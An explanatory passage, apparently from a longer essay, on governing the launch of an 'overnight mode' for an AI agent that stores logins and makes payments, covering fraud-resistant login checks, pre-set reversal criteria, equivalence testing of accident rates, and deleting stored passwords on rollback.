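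Preventing misuse requires a different kind of friction, because a fraudster will willingly approve four payments. Requiring users to prove they control each account before the agent can store its login would stop some people from using a stolen password, but not a thief who also controls the victim's phone. Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) argue in *Protecting society from AI misuse* that restrictions on capabilities are warranted when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be targeted. The login check would be targeted, because honest users would go through it only once per account.

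### Results that should reverse the launch

Before the launch, the developer should write down which results would lead it to withdraw the feature, since a popular feature is hard to withdraw. When the harm is serious, waiting for a statistically significant rise in accidents is a poor rule. In the trial with 2.35 million sessions in each half, this rule would typically mean waiting until about 47 accidents had happened with the feature on.

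A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the feature is safe. If the trial ends with 24 accidents without overnight mode and 30 with it, the true change could be anything from a 27 per cent fall to slightly more than a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which the developer must show that any increase is below a limit set in advance. If the limit is 50 per cent, this trial fails the test, and the developer should stop expanding the feature until there is more evidence.

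Some signs would justify a reversal much sooner. One is growth in dangerous actions beyond the break-even, which planted tests and a review of serious blocks could reveal within days. Another is a group of new accounts using overnight mode for fraud whose owners have no history of misuse on any tool, which would be direct evidence that the feature is creating offenders. A single severe accident can also be enough. If the developer had estimated fewer than one such accident per 100 million sessions, that estimate implied at most a 2 per cent chance of seeing any in 2 million sessions, so it was probably wrong.

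Reversing the launch means deleting the stored logins as well as hiding the button. Otherwise, a thief who breaks into an agent account could still find every password the user saved there.
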